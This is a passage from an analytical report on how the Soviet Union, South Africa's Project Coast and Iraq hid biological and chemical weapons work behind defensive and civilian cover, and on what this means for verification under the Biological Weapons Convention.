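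The sponsor should say at the start what will happen to the product, because people are reluctant to destroy something that was hard to make. The CIA's branch chief kept the toxin for that reason. A reviewer can set a date for destruction, have someone from outside the project witness it, and check what remains against an inventory. Miller and colleagues report that the CIA ended Clear Vision but do not say what it did with the bomblet. If the State Department lawyer was right, the agency could not lawfully keep it, even in a museum.

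## How the Soviet programme used protective and civilian cover

The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme any country has had and hid it partly behind a genuine defensive programme, whereas the secret American projects were exceptions in a mostly defensive programme. Russia has kept the military records closed, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked in the supposedly civilian laboratories. They can describe the cover stories well but knew little about how the generals planned to use the weapons.

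### Who ran the programme

Soviet work on biological weapons began with a secret 1928 decree that gave tasks to both the army and the civilian health authorities. In *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, Zilinskas (2006) wrote that he knew of no other country that had involved its health service in an offensive programme.

By the late 1960s, the Soviet biological weapons work was going so badly that the military command considered ending it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, helped rescue it by arguing that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Several former weapons scientists thought that he cared little about weapons and wanted money and influence in Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West's. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". *The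 Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to build a much larger programme between 1969 and 1971.

The Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate took command of both offensive and defensive work. General Yefim Smirnov, the leading military advocate of biological weapons, ran it until 1985.

| Organisation | Apparent role | Secret role |
|---|---|---|
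| 15th Directorate, Defence Ministry | None: it used a post office box number as its name | Directed all the work and had its own institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk |
| Biopreparat | Civilian drug research and production | Ferment, the programme for weapons against people |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Research on animal and crop diseases | Ekology, the programme for weapons against livestock and crops |
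| Anti-plague institutes, Health Ministry | Public protection against dangerous infections | Problem 5, the defensive programme, and help for Ferment |

A top-secret order of 1971 created Biopreparat. Slides by Milton Leitenberg, published by the University of Maryland research centre CISSM, list five main sites, including Obolensk near Moscow, the virus institute Vector in Siberia, and a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Another 40 sites included factories that would start making weapons in wartime. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, similarly gives a total of more than forty in his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999).

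Estimates of staff numbers are much rougher. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), an obituary of a Biopreparat director, gives several thousand scientists and technicians for the whole organisation. This looks low, because Vector alone employed 4,200 people, although that figure presumably includes guards, cleaners and clerks. Neither number covers the military institutes, the agricultural institutes or the anti-plague system. Zilinskas estimates that by the late 1980s the Soviet programme was probably more than ten times as large as the American one had been before 1969.

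### What outsiders and staff heard

The Soviet government gave every secret activity an official cover story, called a legend, and Biopreparat had two. According to Leitenberg's slides, the "open legend" was that an institute did civilian work. About 15 per cent of the work was civilian, which gave staff something to tell the local population. The "closed legend" was that the institute did secret defensive research for Problem 5. Only people with a special "F clearance" officially learned that the research was for weapons, and at Vector 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance.

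The closed legend explained what the open one could not, such as why a drug company would need two KGB departments in each institute. If a regional official asked about the local laboratory, the answer was that its research was defensive and therefore secret. The official could accept this without learning anything, and would have had good reason not to ask again.

It is uncertain how many of the staff believed the cover stories. Zilinskas writes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians were unaware of the ultimate purpose of their work. Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist who became a senior figure in Biopreparat, said that only someone very young could have failed to understand it. Former employees have a motive to deny knowing. But the authorities divided the work into small tasks, and a technician who measured how well a microbe grew would have done much the same in a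 vaccine laboratory.

The government also kept the BWC's terms from its own scientists. *Pravda* reported that the treaty had entered into force but did not print Article I or the article that requires states to destroy their stocks. Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the treaty. Scientists at the military institutes knew of it, but heard that the United States was making biological weapons anyway and that their own job was to defend the motherland. The KGB repeated the claim about the United States at briefings without offering evidence.

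Biopreparat's military staff also lived under cover. Alibek was a colonel but never wore a uniform, and he carried two identity documents, one giving his military rank and the other identifying him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat.

### Problem 5 and what it gave to Ferment

Problem 5 took its name from the fifth in a series of commissions that the Health Ministry and the Academy of Medical Sciences set up to deal with plague, cholera and other dangerous diseases. Reported dates for its founding range from the 1950s to the 1970s. The Defence Ministry sent its research orders to the Health Ministry. A commission at the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow then chose laboratories to do the work, and the results went back to the military. At least one general, possibly two, headed the programme, but civilians did most of the research.

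The defensive work was real. One project, code-named Lamp, tested antibiotics from around the world against bacteria that an enemy might use. Scientists at the Almaty anti-plague institute developed a new plague vaccine, which went into production, but the authorities withdrew it a year later because of bad side effects. Anti-plague institutes and stations trained mobile teams of about 20 people to identify the agent after a biological attack, and in the 1970s these teams helped contain cholera outbreaks in Georgia. Before the 1980 Moscow Olympics, Problem 5 laboratories prepared tests and treatments for exotic viruses that visitors might bring.

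Most of the scientists who did this work had never heard of Problem 5. Institute directors sometimes spent hours translating coded orders into language their staff could understand, and then more time putting the results back into code.

Besides serving as Ferment's cover story, Problem 5 provided it with research and training. Anti-plague scientists collected microbes on field expeditions, studied how dangerous they were, and had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the Defence Ministry. Military analysts monitored all research at the anti-plague institutes and asked for whatever interested them. The institutes also trained military scientists to handle dangerous organisms. The weapons laboratories therefore did not have to repeat the defensive programme's basic work.

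The closest cooperation involved the anti-plague institute in Volgograd. A 1971 decree assigned it entirely to Problem 5, and one of its first tasks was to develop detectors, apparently without success. It also built a large collection of the bacteria that cause glanders and melioidosis, two animal diseases that people can also catch. From 1983 to 1990, Volgograd supplied organisms and expertise to two Biopreparat institutes. The one at Obolensk developed weapons strains and began pilot production. Zilinskas bases this account largely on interviews with unnamed Biopreparat scientists, so it is hard to check.

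If the account is right, Volgograd had a strong protective reason for its collection, because no vaccine existed for either disease and Soviet scientists knew little about them. An inspector who visited only Volgograd could have found a plausible defensive use for every culture there and would have missed the evidence of a violation, which was at Obolensk.

### What Moscow said in 1975

On 24 June 1975 the Soviet representative told the UN disarmament conference that the country had ratified the BWC. According to Zilinskas, the representative added that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme and therefore had no stocks to destroy. Leitenberg's slides quote a narrower statement, that it "does not possess any" biological weapons. Both statements were false, and the denial of any past programme also contradicted a speech that Western newspapers had reported in 1938, in which Marshal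 Kliment Voroshilov said the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use bacteriological weapons if an enemy used them first.

In the statement, Moscow denied having any biological weapons and did not mention defence. It could instead have used the protective exemption, by declaring a biological defence programme and hiding the weapons work inside it.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people. The army had a biological institute there, in a closed area called Compound 19. Reports of an accident first appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany. After the United States raised the matter in 1980, Soviet officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat.

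This story was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and local vets had reported deaths among animals before doctors reported any among people. American intelligence analysts nevertheless came to believe that spores had escaped into the air from the institute. They had found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks, and the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, show that in October 1979 the CIA thought there was too little evidence to attribute the deaths to "unlawful storage" of a biological weapons agent. By 1980 it called the evidence circumstantial but compelling.

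The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. Meselson was sceptical, partly because the intelligence reports included deaths from eating infected meat but contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had also noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had more reason to distrust the intelligence agencies after their claim that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia proved unsubstantiated. In 1988, when Soviet doctors came to the United States to present their case, Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax.

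Moscow did not let Meselson investigate in Sverdlovsk until June 1992. Tissue samples from the autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores. After a second visit in 1993, Meselson's team plotted where the victims had been and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind from Compound 19. Meselson published the result in 1994 and accepted that the anthrax had come from the military site.

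Even this did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the BWC, because a laboratory doing permitted defensive research might also have an accident, as some scientists had pointed out years earlier. Whether the release indicated a violation depended largely on how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, an amount that a vaccine laboratory might well possess. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the figure, and American analysts thought the release had involved pounds. Alibek said that Compound 19 had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale. Other former members of the Soviet programme said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a vent filter.

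The testimony about production is more persuasive than either estimate of the release, because even a small release could have come from a factory. Production also explains why the Soviet government blamed meat instead of admitting to an accident in a vaccine laboratory. Other governments would have responded to that admission by asking to see the laboratory.

Some Russian officers later offered a defensive explanation. In a 1998 interview, General Valentin Yevstigneyev said that in 1979 the institute had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. He claimed to have analysed the outbreak by computer and found that the most likely cause was sabotage meant to discredit the institute. He also said that a workshop at Sverdlovsk had copied small American germ bombs and that the army had tested the copies on an island in the Aral Sea because it needed to learn what kind of cloud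 they would make. The CIA was using almost the same argument at the time to justify Clear Vision, its secret copy of a Soviet bomblet.

### The declaration of 1987

The Soviet Union made its first declaration under the BWC's new confidence-building measures on 13 October 1987. It named ten institutions associated with the Health Ministry, including the Gamaleya Institute, four anti-plague institutes and an anti-plague station in Georgia. Zilinskas treats the list as official evidence that the anti-plague system was substantially involved in biological defence.

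The Soviet list covered defensive institutes fairly well. It left out the anti-plague institutes at Almaty and Stavropol, but Zilinskas thinks this unimportant because both did little for Problem 5. It also named only one of about 80 Soviet anti-plague stations. The Georgian station had unusual standing because it was as large as an institute, studied dangerous viruses and could easily get monkeys for experiments.

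According to Leitenberg's slides, the Soviet Union declared only a defensive programme throughout the Gorbachev years, a serious omission because it also had an offensive one. It listed the Volgograd institute while the institute was helping Obolensk with weapons strains. A reader could have confirmed that the institute existed and studied dangerous diseases for defence, and would still have been misled about its weapons work.

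### The protest of 1990

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in 1989 (in October according to Leitenberg's slides, in March according to Zilinskas). He told British officials about the network behind Biopreparat. In mid-May 1990 the American and British governments jointly and privately protested to Moscow, because they hoped to settle the matter quietly and did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev.

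The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) presents internal Kremlin documents in which senior officials discussed the cover-up. On 15 May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev a memorandum stating that by 1985 the military had developed 12 biological agents and the means of using them. Leitenberg thinks some of the memorandum was false, including a claim that the United States was doing the same. Even so, Gorbachev had been told of the programme in writing. When Western leaders raised it, he first promised to find out and then said there were no such weapons.

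Biopreparat and the commission that supervised Soviet weapons production wrote the official reply. Alibek took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him that "none of what is written here is true". Alibek agreed, and later called the reply a lie from beginning to end.

A separate Soviet draft, headed *Biological weapons*, answered questions that the American secretary of state had raised in May and July. According to the draft, nothing that breached the treaty was happening "at the present time", and "We have no biological weapons." The words "at the present time" look carefully chosen, because they would have allowed Moscow to admit later to past violations without admitting that this reply was false. But research on new weapons was still going on, so even the narrower claim was untrue.

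### Alibek and Yeltsin

Pasechnik's information did not reach the public for some time. The Spectator (1993) quoted him by name that January, although Zilinskas dates his public identification to 1994. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had admitted the violation.

President Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the anthrax outbreak and believed that the KGB and the military had lied about its cause. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that the American accusations were correct. On 11 April Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme, and in May he told a newspaper that Russian experts "did everything possible" to keep the president from learning the truth.

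Leitenberg gives Yeltsin less credit and says Washington forced the public disclosure. Yeltsin promised to dismiss several officials who had run or defended the programme, but never did. In September 1992 Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain that acknowledged the Soviet violation. Alibek moved to the United States the same year and gave American officials what his memoir calls their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat.

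American and British experts began visiting Biopreparat sites in 1991, but they never got into the military institutes. Since Vladimir Putin took power at the end of 1999, Russia has gone back to claiming that all the Soviet work was defensive.

### A vaccine project at Vector

Scientists at Vector combined vaccinia, the harmless relative of smallpox used in smallpox vaccine, with genes from Venezuelan equine encephalitis (VEE), a virus that infects horses and people. Both sides agree that they did this but disagree about why.

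Alibek told the US Senate that the project was weapons research. In his account, vaccinia was a stand-in for smallpox, and the scientists would apply the technique to smallpox once it worked. Vector's officials replied that they had wanted a better vaccine against VEE. They said the existing live vaccines had side effects and gave fairly weak protection, and that the killed ones gave even less.

The officials' explanation made scientific sense. Laboratories around the world use vaccinia to carry genes from other viruses because it provokes a strong immune response. Joel Dalrymple of the US Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases used it in work on vaccines against several diseases, and lectured on the subject in Siberia to an audience that included scientists from Vector. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* also compares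 the Vector project with vaccine research by George Korch, later deputy director of NBACC, who used the same VEE strain as the Russians.

Alibek replied that the vaccine explanation was a cover story, or "legend". As deputy head of Biopreparat, he had known the project as part of the weapons programme. His account is much better evidence of the project's purpose than anything in the experiment itself, but it depends on his reliability. Alibek also claims in his memoir that Soviet engineers had adapted long-range missiles to carry germs by the 1970s, whereas Leitenberg states in his slides that they never completed such a system. American researchers doubted that the smallpox combination would have worked.

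Leitenberg first concluded that nobody could settle the dispute from the two claims alone. Years of interviews with former Soviet scientists then provided more information about the programme, and the later slides list the same combination of viruses under Chimera, a branch of Ferment. Alibek is therefore probably right about why Biopreparat paid for the work. Some of the scientists may still have believed they were making a vaccine, and the result could have been useful for one.

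### Whether the exemption helped

The strongest case for blaming the exemption comes from its use inside the Soviet Union. "Defensive and therefore secret" was a convincing explanation because defensive work was lawful and respectable. It let Biopreparat employ thousands of people on weapons while telling only a few of them the work's purpose. The exemption also helped after anthrax escaped from Compound 19, since even proof of the escape left room for an innocent explanation. Russian officials still rely on it.

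The protective exemption probably had little to do with the Soviet decision to cheat. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons for more than 40 years before the treaty existed, and it decided to expand while the treaty was still under negotiation or had only just been drafted. Zilinskas identifies six factors behind the decision, including the old programme, pressure from scientists, the military's desire for Western technology and a high probability of keeping the work secret. The cover on that list was the civilian biotechnology industry. A treaty with no protective exemption would still have had to allow that industry to make medicines.

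The secrecy of Problem 5 is also evidence against the idea that the exemption was essential, because a government that wanted to use lawful defence as cover would have had good reason to publicise its defensive work. The Soviet Union classified all Problem 5 research as top secret, and Soviet authors who wrote openly about biological defence relied almost entirely on Western sources. The Gamaleya Institute collected more than 30 volumes of Problem 5 reports. In the mid-1990s its former director, Yu. G. Suchkov, tried to declassify the parts on subjects such as decontamination, but a general blocked the request.

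The best evidence that inspection mattered more comes from the talks on chemical weapons. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing biological weapons because it expected the future CWC to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It therefore set a timetable for destroying the stocks and the lines that filled the weapons. The military and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, but between 1989 and 1991 they removed filling machines and destroyed the stockpile, which the BWC had required them to do by the end of 1975.

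Advanced research continued. This would make sense if officials were considering what they could explain, since they could describe a dangerous culture as vaccine research but could hardly explain a machine for filling bombs. However, some production also continued, and the Kremlin papers may not give the real reasons. Still, the pattern suggests that the exemption was most useful to the Soviet Union for research and development, while the lack of inspectors protected the entire programme.

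The two causes also worked together, because the closed legend depended on people accepting that defensive work had to be secret. If Soviet law had required every defensive project to be public, a curious official could have asked to see the file. But a government willing to break a treaty would probably have broken its own law too.

### American deception and Soviet suspicion

The United States may have given the Soviet leadership another reason to cheat. In the 1960s, US agencies used double agents to mislead Moscow about American chemical and biological weapons. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the agencies also spread a false story that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The deception lasted until mid-1971, when a participant in an FBI briefing alerted the National Security Council staff. It overlapped with the period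 in which the Soviet Union decided to expand its own programme.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history, call the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg doubts that it changed the outcome. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. None of the available Central Committee documents mentions the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders believed in 1971. The interviews are better evidence, although few of the people who made the decision were alive or willing to talk.

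Soviet officials had many other reasons for suspicion. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for new weapons. General Smirnov probably argued that the United States had closed its weapons laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. That claim would have been hard to disprove because the United States had kept its defensive research. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and afterwards complained that the visit had been superficial.

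## How Project Coast used defensive cover in South Africa

South Africa signed the BWC on 10 April 1972 and ratified it in November 1975, according to *How Mbeki’s NPA failed to hold Wouter Basson accountable* (James, 2026). Six years after ratification, its armed forces began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological weapons programme far smaller than the Soviet one. The programme produced protective equipment for soldiers, tonnes of tear gas, and small amounts of poison for killing opponents of apartheid.

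Much of what is publicly known about Coast comes from two people who worked on the investigation by South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), the historian Chandré Gould and the pharmacologist Peter Folb. They had unusually good material, including minutes, laboratory reports and more than 50 interviews. But Gould (2005) acknowledges in *South Africa’s chemical and biological warfare programme 1981* that the scientists wanted to appear in a good light. A court also acquitted the programme's leader of every charge.

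### The threat from Angola

South Africa invaded Angola in 1975 and fought on and off against its Cuban-backed government until 1988. In the early years its troops captured Cuban vehicles with air filters, gas masks and nerve gas antidotes. General Daniel Knobel, who later managed Project Coast as surgeon general, told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that the army took this as a sign that the Cubans meant to use gas. Gould and Folb (2000), in *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program*, report this as the official justification for the programme. The inference was weak because masks and antidotes only protect their owners, but a commander could reasonably have wanted the same protection for South African soldiers.

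The military also had a motive at home. In 1976 police shot schoolchildren who were protesting in Soweto, and General Constand Viljoen, a former head of the Defence Force, said the diplomatic damage made the army look for other ways to control crowds. In 2000 Gould and Folb called Angola the primary reason for the programme, but *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) concludes that the programme's main purpose was to deal with political opposition inside the country. The later view fits the programme's products better. It also fits the dates, since defensive training for troops began only in 1988, the year the large battles in Angola ended.

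The Defence Force's doctrine went well beyond defence. It accepted chemical warfare "on a proactive basis to ensure the survival of the state", and gave controlling unrest as an example.

In 1981 the military leadership sent Wouter Basson, a young army doctor, abroad to study other countries' programmes in secret. Basson reported that these countries left offensive research to civilian front companies and used military laboratories only to turn the results into weapons. According to Gould and Folb, he was wrong about the West. His description was closer to the Soviet arrangement with Biopreparat.

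The defence minister approved Project Coast late in 1981. Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, thought the work too sensitive to take on, so the Defence Force ran it alone. Basson became project officer and reported to a Co-ordinating Management Committee, whose members included the chief of the Defence Force, the surgeon general and the chiefs of staff for finance and intelligence.

### Three companies

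The programme worked through companies that looked private but depended on military contracts.

| | Protechnik | Delta G Scientific | Roodeplaat Research Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | Later 1980s | April 1982 | November 1982 |
| Work | Protective equipment | Chemical research and production | Research on bacteria, toxins and other poisons |
| Scale of output | Equipment, not agents | Tonnes | Small batches |
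| Official explanation | Protecting troops | Crowd control, and retaliation after a gas attack | Study only, with no plan to make weapons |

Protechnik's work was the easiest to justify, because soldiers who may face gas need equipment that works. But the company shared staff with the rest of the programme. Jan Lourens, who ran Protechnik, also designed devices for poisoning people covertly and later asked the TRC for amnesty for this. An inspector who saw only Protechnik's site would have missed the weapons work, as would one who saw only the Soviet institute at Volgograd.

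Delta G's main product was CR, a tear gas more potent than the CS that most police forces use. By 1989 Project Coast had made 20 tonnes of it, and the army had put half into munitions. Evidence at Basson's trial showed that an Armscor subsidiary had loaded CR into 11,966 hand grenades and 1,373 artillery shells, among other munitions. The shells were for a gun with a range of up to 40 kilometres, which is unsuitable for dispersing a crowd.

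Knobel told the TRC that the army would have considered using CR to retaliate for a chemical attack, as the Geneva Protocol allowed. That argument had some merit in the 1980s, because the CWC did not yet exist and the BWC did not cover CR, which is a synthetic chemical and not a toxin.

Roodeplaat had no such excuse. Gould and Folb found no evidence of large-scale production there, but the laboratory held enough cholera and other bacteria to start epidemics. A document known as the sales list recorded what it had supplied to police and military operators, including anthrax-contaminated cigarettes and poisoned household items. Knobel told the TRC that nobody had ever considered making weapons from the organisms and toxins that Roodeplaat studied, but at the same hearing he identified some items on the list as assassination weapons.

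Roodeplaat's scientists also tried, and failed, to develop a vaccine that would prevent pregnancy. They told the TRC they had believed it was meant to be given to black women without their knowledge or consent.

### Why the defensive explanation worked

Protective work gave Project Coast a reason to exist and to operate in secret. South Africa was under international sanctions, and Knobel said the threat justified buying equipment on the black market or stealing technology. An auditor who found an odd payment to a foreign middleman would therefore have had an innocent explanation for it. Petro Theron, who audited the front companies, testified that only Basson knew which substances the project bought, what they cost and whether anyone used them.

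Ministers and presidents also depended on Basson, who wrote the reports on the programme for senior politicians. Gould found that these reports changed only slightly over the years. They formed the basis of briefings for President F. W. de Klerk in 1990, the defence minister in 1993 and President Nelson Mandela in 1994. In them, Basson argued that the country had needed such a programme for its defence. Gould thinks he kept the language vague so that both he and his readers could later deny knowing about parts of the work.

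The defensive explanation was probably less convincing inside the laboratories. The programme was compartmentalised, and few people knew its full extent. But scientists at Roodeplaat were looking for poisons that could be given covertly and not traced after death, which is hard to mistake for work on protecting soldiers. Some of them seem to have worried about the law. In a 1991 document, Basson complained that they lacked strategic perspective and thought South Africa would have to join Western efforts to ban these weapons, when no country involved was considering giving up biological ones.

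By then, South Africa had been a party to the BWC for almost 16 years. The chief of the Defence Force, the defence minister and the finance minister all signed the document, so they cannot simply have been misled by talk of defensive work such as masks and antidotes.

### What the supervising committee did not ask

The committee's minutes are short. Gould concludes that the members recorded only what they thought they needed to show that they controlled the money. But their control was poor. A front company called Infladel passed funds from a secret defence account to the laboratories, and prosecutors later accused Basson of embezzling 36 million rand. The court acquitted him of this as well, but the dispute suggests that the accounts were unclear.

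Knobel testified that the committee did not want to know which people or countries Basson dealt with, or the details of foreign bank accounts. The operational reason was that foreign suppliers were not supposed to find out that they were selling to the South African military. That does not explain why the members failed to find out what Roodeplaat was making and who received it, since they could have asked about both without learning any supplier's name.

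Basson's lawyer also said the committee had not wanted to know. Gould and Folb could not decide whether this was true or a way of protecting senior officers from the criminal charges. Both are possible, and officers who suspected the truth had good reason not to ask for it in writing.

The committee made some decisions that required knowledge of the work. In October 1992, for instance, it approved faster foreign purchasing because the CWC was about to open for signature.

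In March 1990 de Klerk ordered Project Coast not to produce lethal chemical agents, but the order did not rule out agents that disable people. That October the Defence Council approved further work on weapons using CR, the incapacitating agent BZ, the drug MDMA (Ecstasy) and a relative of the sedative methaqualone. *De Klerk shocked when Project Coast revealed as apartheid biological weapons programme* (James, 2026) describes de Klerk as appalled by the discovery and says he suspended those involved, but he must already have known something about the programme to give the March 1990 order.

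### The treaty and the front companies

Gould finds that the military considered South Africa's BWC obligations when it set up Project Coast, and that these obligations influenced how it organised the programme but did not stop it from going ahead. The front companies made it hard for foreigners and other parts of the South African state to trace the work to the armed forces.

The Biological Weapons Convention was probably not the only reason for the front companies. Adriaan Goosen, Roodeplaat's first managing director, told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that a company could pay scientists better than the army could and let them mix freely with foreign colleagues. A company could also buy substances that a military unit could not. South Africa might well have used front companies without the treaty, although it would have had less to hide.

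Officials responded to the CWC in much the same way. According to Gould and Folb, documents confirm that when South Africa signed it on 14 January 1993, there was a plan to conceal the production and stockpiling of CR. Nine days later the military supposedly destroyed the project's drugs and chemical agents, a destruction that Gould and Folb call "alleged". Delta G made its final delivery of MDMA in February.

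### How the programme came to light

According to Gould, the United States had enough information to know that Project Coast existed but did not press South Africa to end it until 1993, when a democratic election was approaching. Gould blames political expediency for the delay. In April 1994, shortly before the vote, American and British diplomats took a joint protest to de Klerk. By then the programme had largely shut down, and both governments had reason to worry about where its knowledge and materials would go.

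A drug case exposed the programme after South Africa's declarations to the other BWC parties had not. Before 1997 the public knew little beyond press reports that Coast existed and that its front companies had been sold to their managers and staff. Then the police narcotics division arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing in Ecstasy, and investigators found trunks of Project Coast documents at the home of an associate. The TRC questioned scientists and officers in public in June 1998.

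Even the hearings left much unexplained. Rappert, Tandwa and Gould write in *Verification and Transparency* that it is still unclear how many people the programme harmed. They also find that other governments came to trust South Africa's commitment to the BWC without a full account of the programme. That trust may have been justified, because a new government with different enemies had taken over, but it was based on that change rather than on anything a BWC declaration had established.

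### Basson's trial and the medical council

Basson's criminal trial began in October 1999. The 67 original charges included 229 murders, fraud and drug trafficking. Judge Willie Hartzenberg acquitted him on 11 April 2002, finding that the state had not proved its case and that Basson had followed orders as a soldier. The prosecutor, Anton Ackermann, had accused the judge of bias and asked him to step down. In October 2005 prosecutors decided not to pursue further charges, according to South African History Online's *The NPA does not pursue charges against Wouter Basson* (2011).

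South Africans still disagree about who was to blame for the failed prosecution. James and two co-writers point to legal missteps, political caution and problems with the evidence. Torie Pretorius, a former head of the unit that prosecuted such crimes, told an official inquiry in May 2026 that the prosecutors had been meticulous and the judge had made errors, some of which the Constitutional Court later confirmed.

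The professional case has lasted even longer. Complaints reached the Health Professions Council around 2000, and in December 2013 its committee found Basson guilty of unprofessional conduct. Basson then challenged two committee members as possibly biased and won in 2019. The council's appeals failed, and it appointed a new committee in 2023 (Venter, 2026, *Why HPCSA wants Dr Wouter Basson hauled before disciplinary hearing*).

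Basson next asked the High Court to stop the proceedings permanently, arguing that the events were at least 40 years old and that he had acted as a soldier, not as a doctor with patients. Judge Irene de Vos refused around the start of April 2026, partly because the charges were so serious. According to Daily Maverick (2026), they concern large-scale production of drugs and tear gas, CR in mortar bombs used in Angola, substances for sedating and abducting prisoners, and cyanide capsules for special units. The ruling allowed a new hearing to go ahead. Basson, who is in his mid-seventies and still practises as a cardiologist, could lose the right to work as a doctor as a result of that hearing.

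### Poison in small amounts

In 1989 security police tried to murder Frank Chikane, a clergyman campaigning for sanctions against South Africa, by putting poison on his clothes. This is one of the better-established cases, because a former police minister, a former police commissioner and three officers accepted responsibility in a 2007 plea bargain, for which they received suspended sentences. Roodeplaat's involvement is less certain. Chikane told the inquiry in May 2026 that one of the laboratory's toxicologists had played a central part (Daily Maverick, 2026). However, the charge that Basson and the laboratory had conspired in such killings was dismissed, and investigators did not pursue it further. After apartheid ended, Chikane became secretary of the cabinet and received the keys to the Roodeplaat vault that held the type of poison used on him.

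Poisonings like this one require so little material that the one-tonne limit the CWC later set would not have hindered them. Some poisons suited to assassination are also related to ordinary farm pesticides.

Inspectors looking for large plants would have gone to Delta G and found tonnes of tear gas, which even the CWC lets a government hold for policing. The artillery shells would have been better evidence of a military purpose than the amount of gas. The biological violation was at Roodeplaat, which held agents in quantities that a veterinary laboratory might keep.

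Roodeplaat's sales list was far better evidence of the laboratory's purpose than any measurement of its stocks. An anthrax culture may be kept for vaccine work, but the list included anthrax in cigarettes, which were already weapons. The search for untraceable poisons also suggested an offensive purpose. A defensive laboratory might study such poisons to improve post-mortem tests, but it would then be able to show work on those tests and would have no reason to supply the poisons to the police.

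## How Iraq's civilian and defensive explanations failed

Weapons inspectors were mainly responsible for exposing Iraq's program, whereas Project Coast came to light through a drug case. Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, so it did not legally need the protective exemption while it was making its weapons.

In April 1991, the ceasefire terms in Security Council resolution 687 required Iraq to give up all biological weapons and agents, along with the related research and production facilities. Iraq had to declare all of these, and the UN Special Commission had to verify the declaration. Its inspectors could arrive without notice, interview staff, take samples, read records and photograph sites from the air. UNMOVIC, which replaced the Commission in 1999, thought future inspections were unlikely to be modelled on such powers to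 go anywhere at any time.

Iraq's army also did genuine defensive work. It set up a Chemical Corps in 1964 to protect troops, and officers trained abroad in detection, decontamination and the medical effects of biological agents. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* describes this work as legitimate but also as an important prerequisite for the weapons that followed. In 1974, the government founded an institute that began the first biological weapons work and appointed a Chemical Corps major as its chairman.

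### Iraq's changing story

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons or related items. It later acknowledged that, soon after accepting the resolution, its leaders had decided to remove traces of the programme and admit only to research and development. By the time the first biological weapons inspectors arrived in August, staff had cleaned the sites and rehearsed a cover story.

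Officials then told the inspectors about military research at Salman Pak, a site south-east of Baghdad. They said ten people had worked there until 1990 and written ten basic papers on three kinds of bacteria. Iraq called the project defensive and still gave this account in March 1995. The story was modest enough to be believable, and it explained why a military laboratory had imported dangerous bacteria.

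Iraq's defensive explanation could not account for Al Hakam, a large plant in the desert west of Baghdad, because a program with ten researchers would not need a factory. From May 1991, Iraq therefore presented Al Hakam as a civilian plant for making vaccines or single-cell protein (microbes grown as animal feed). Iraq maintained both explanations for four years.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. It repeated the denial in a formal declaration on 4 August. Three days later General Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had controlled the programme, left Baghdad for Jordan. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (October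 1995). Iraq later revised the number of bombs to 157.

Officials then said Iraq had meant the weapons themselves for defense, as a last resort if an enemy attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons. At other times they described the weapons as a way to counter a larger army. The Special Commission pointed out that orders to retaliate after a nuclear attack did not rule out striking first. Even retaliation would not have counted as a protective purpose under the BWC.

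### Why Al Hakam divided the inspectors

Inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991. They took several samples, and the one outside laboratory that analysed them found no biological warfare agents. But the inspectors reported that the site looked odd for a feed plant. They suspected that Iraq had planned it as the next stage of a weapons programme, though they had no evidence that Iraq had made anything there.

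Most of the odd features had a possible innocent explanation. Iraq offered the one about air filters, and a sympathetic visitor could have thought of the others.

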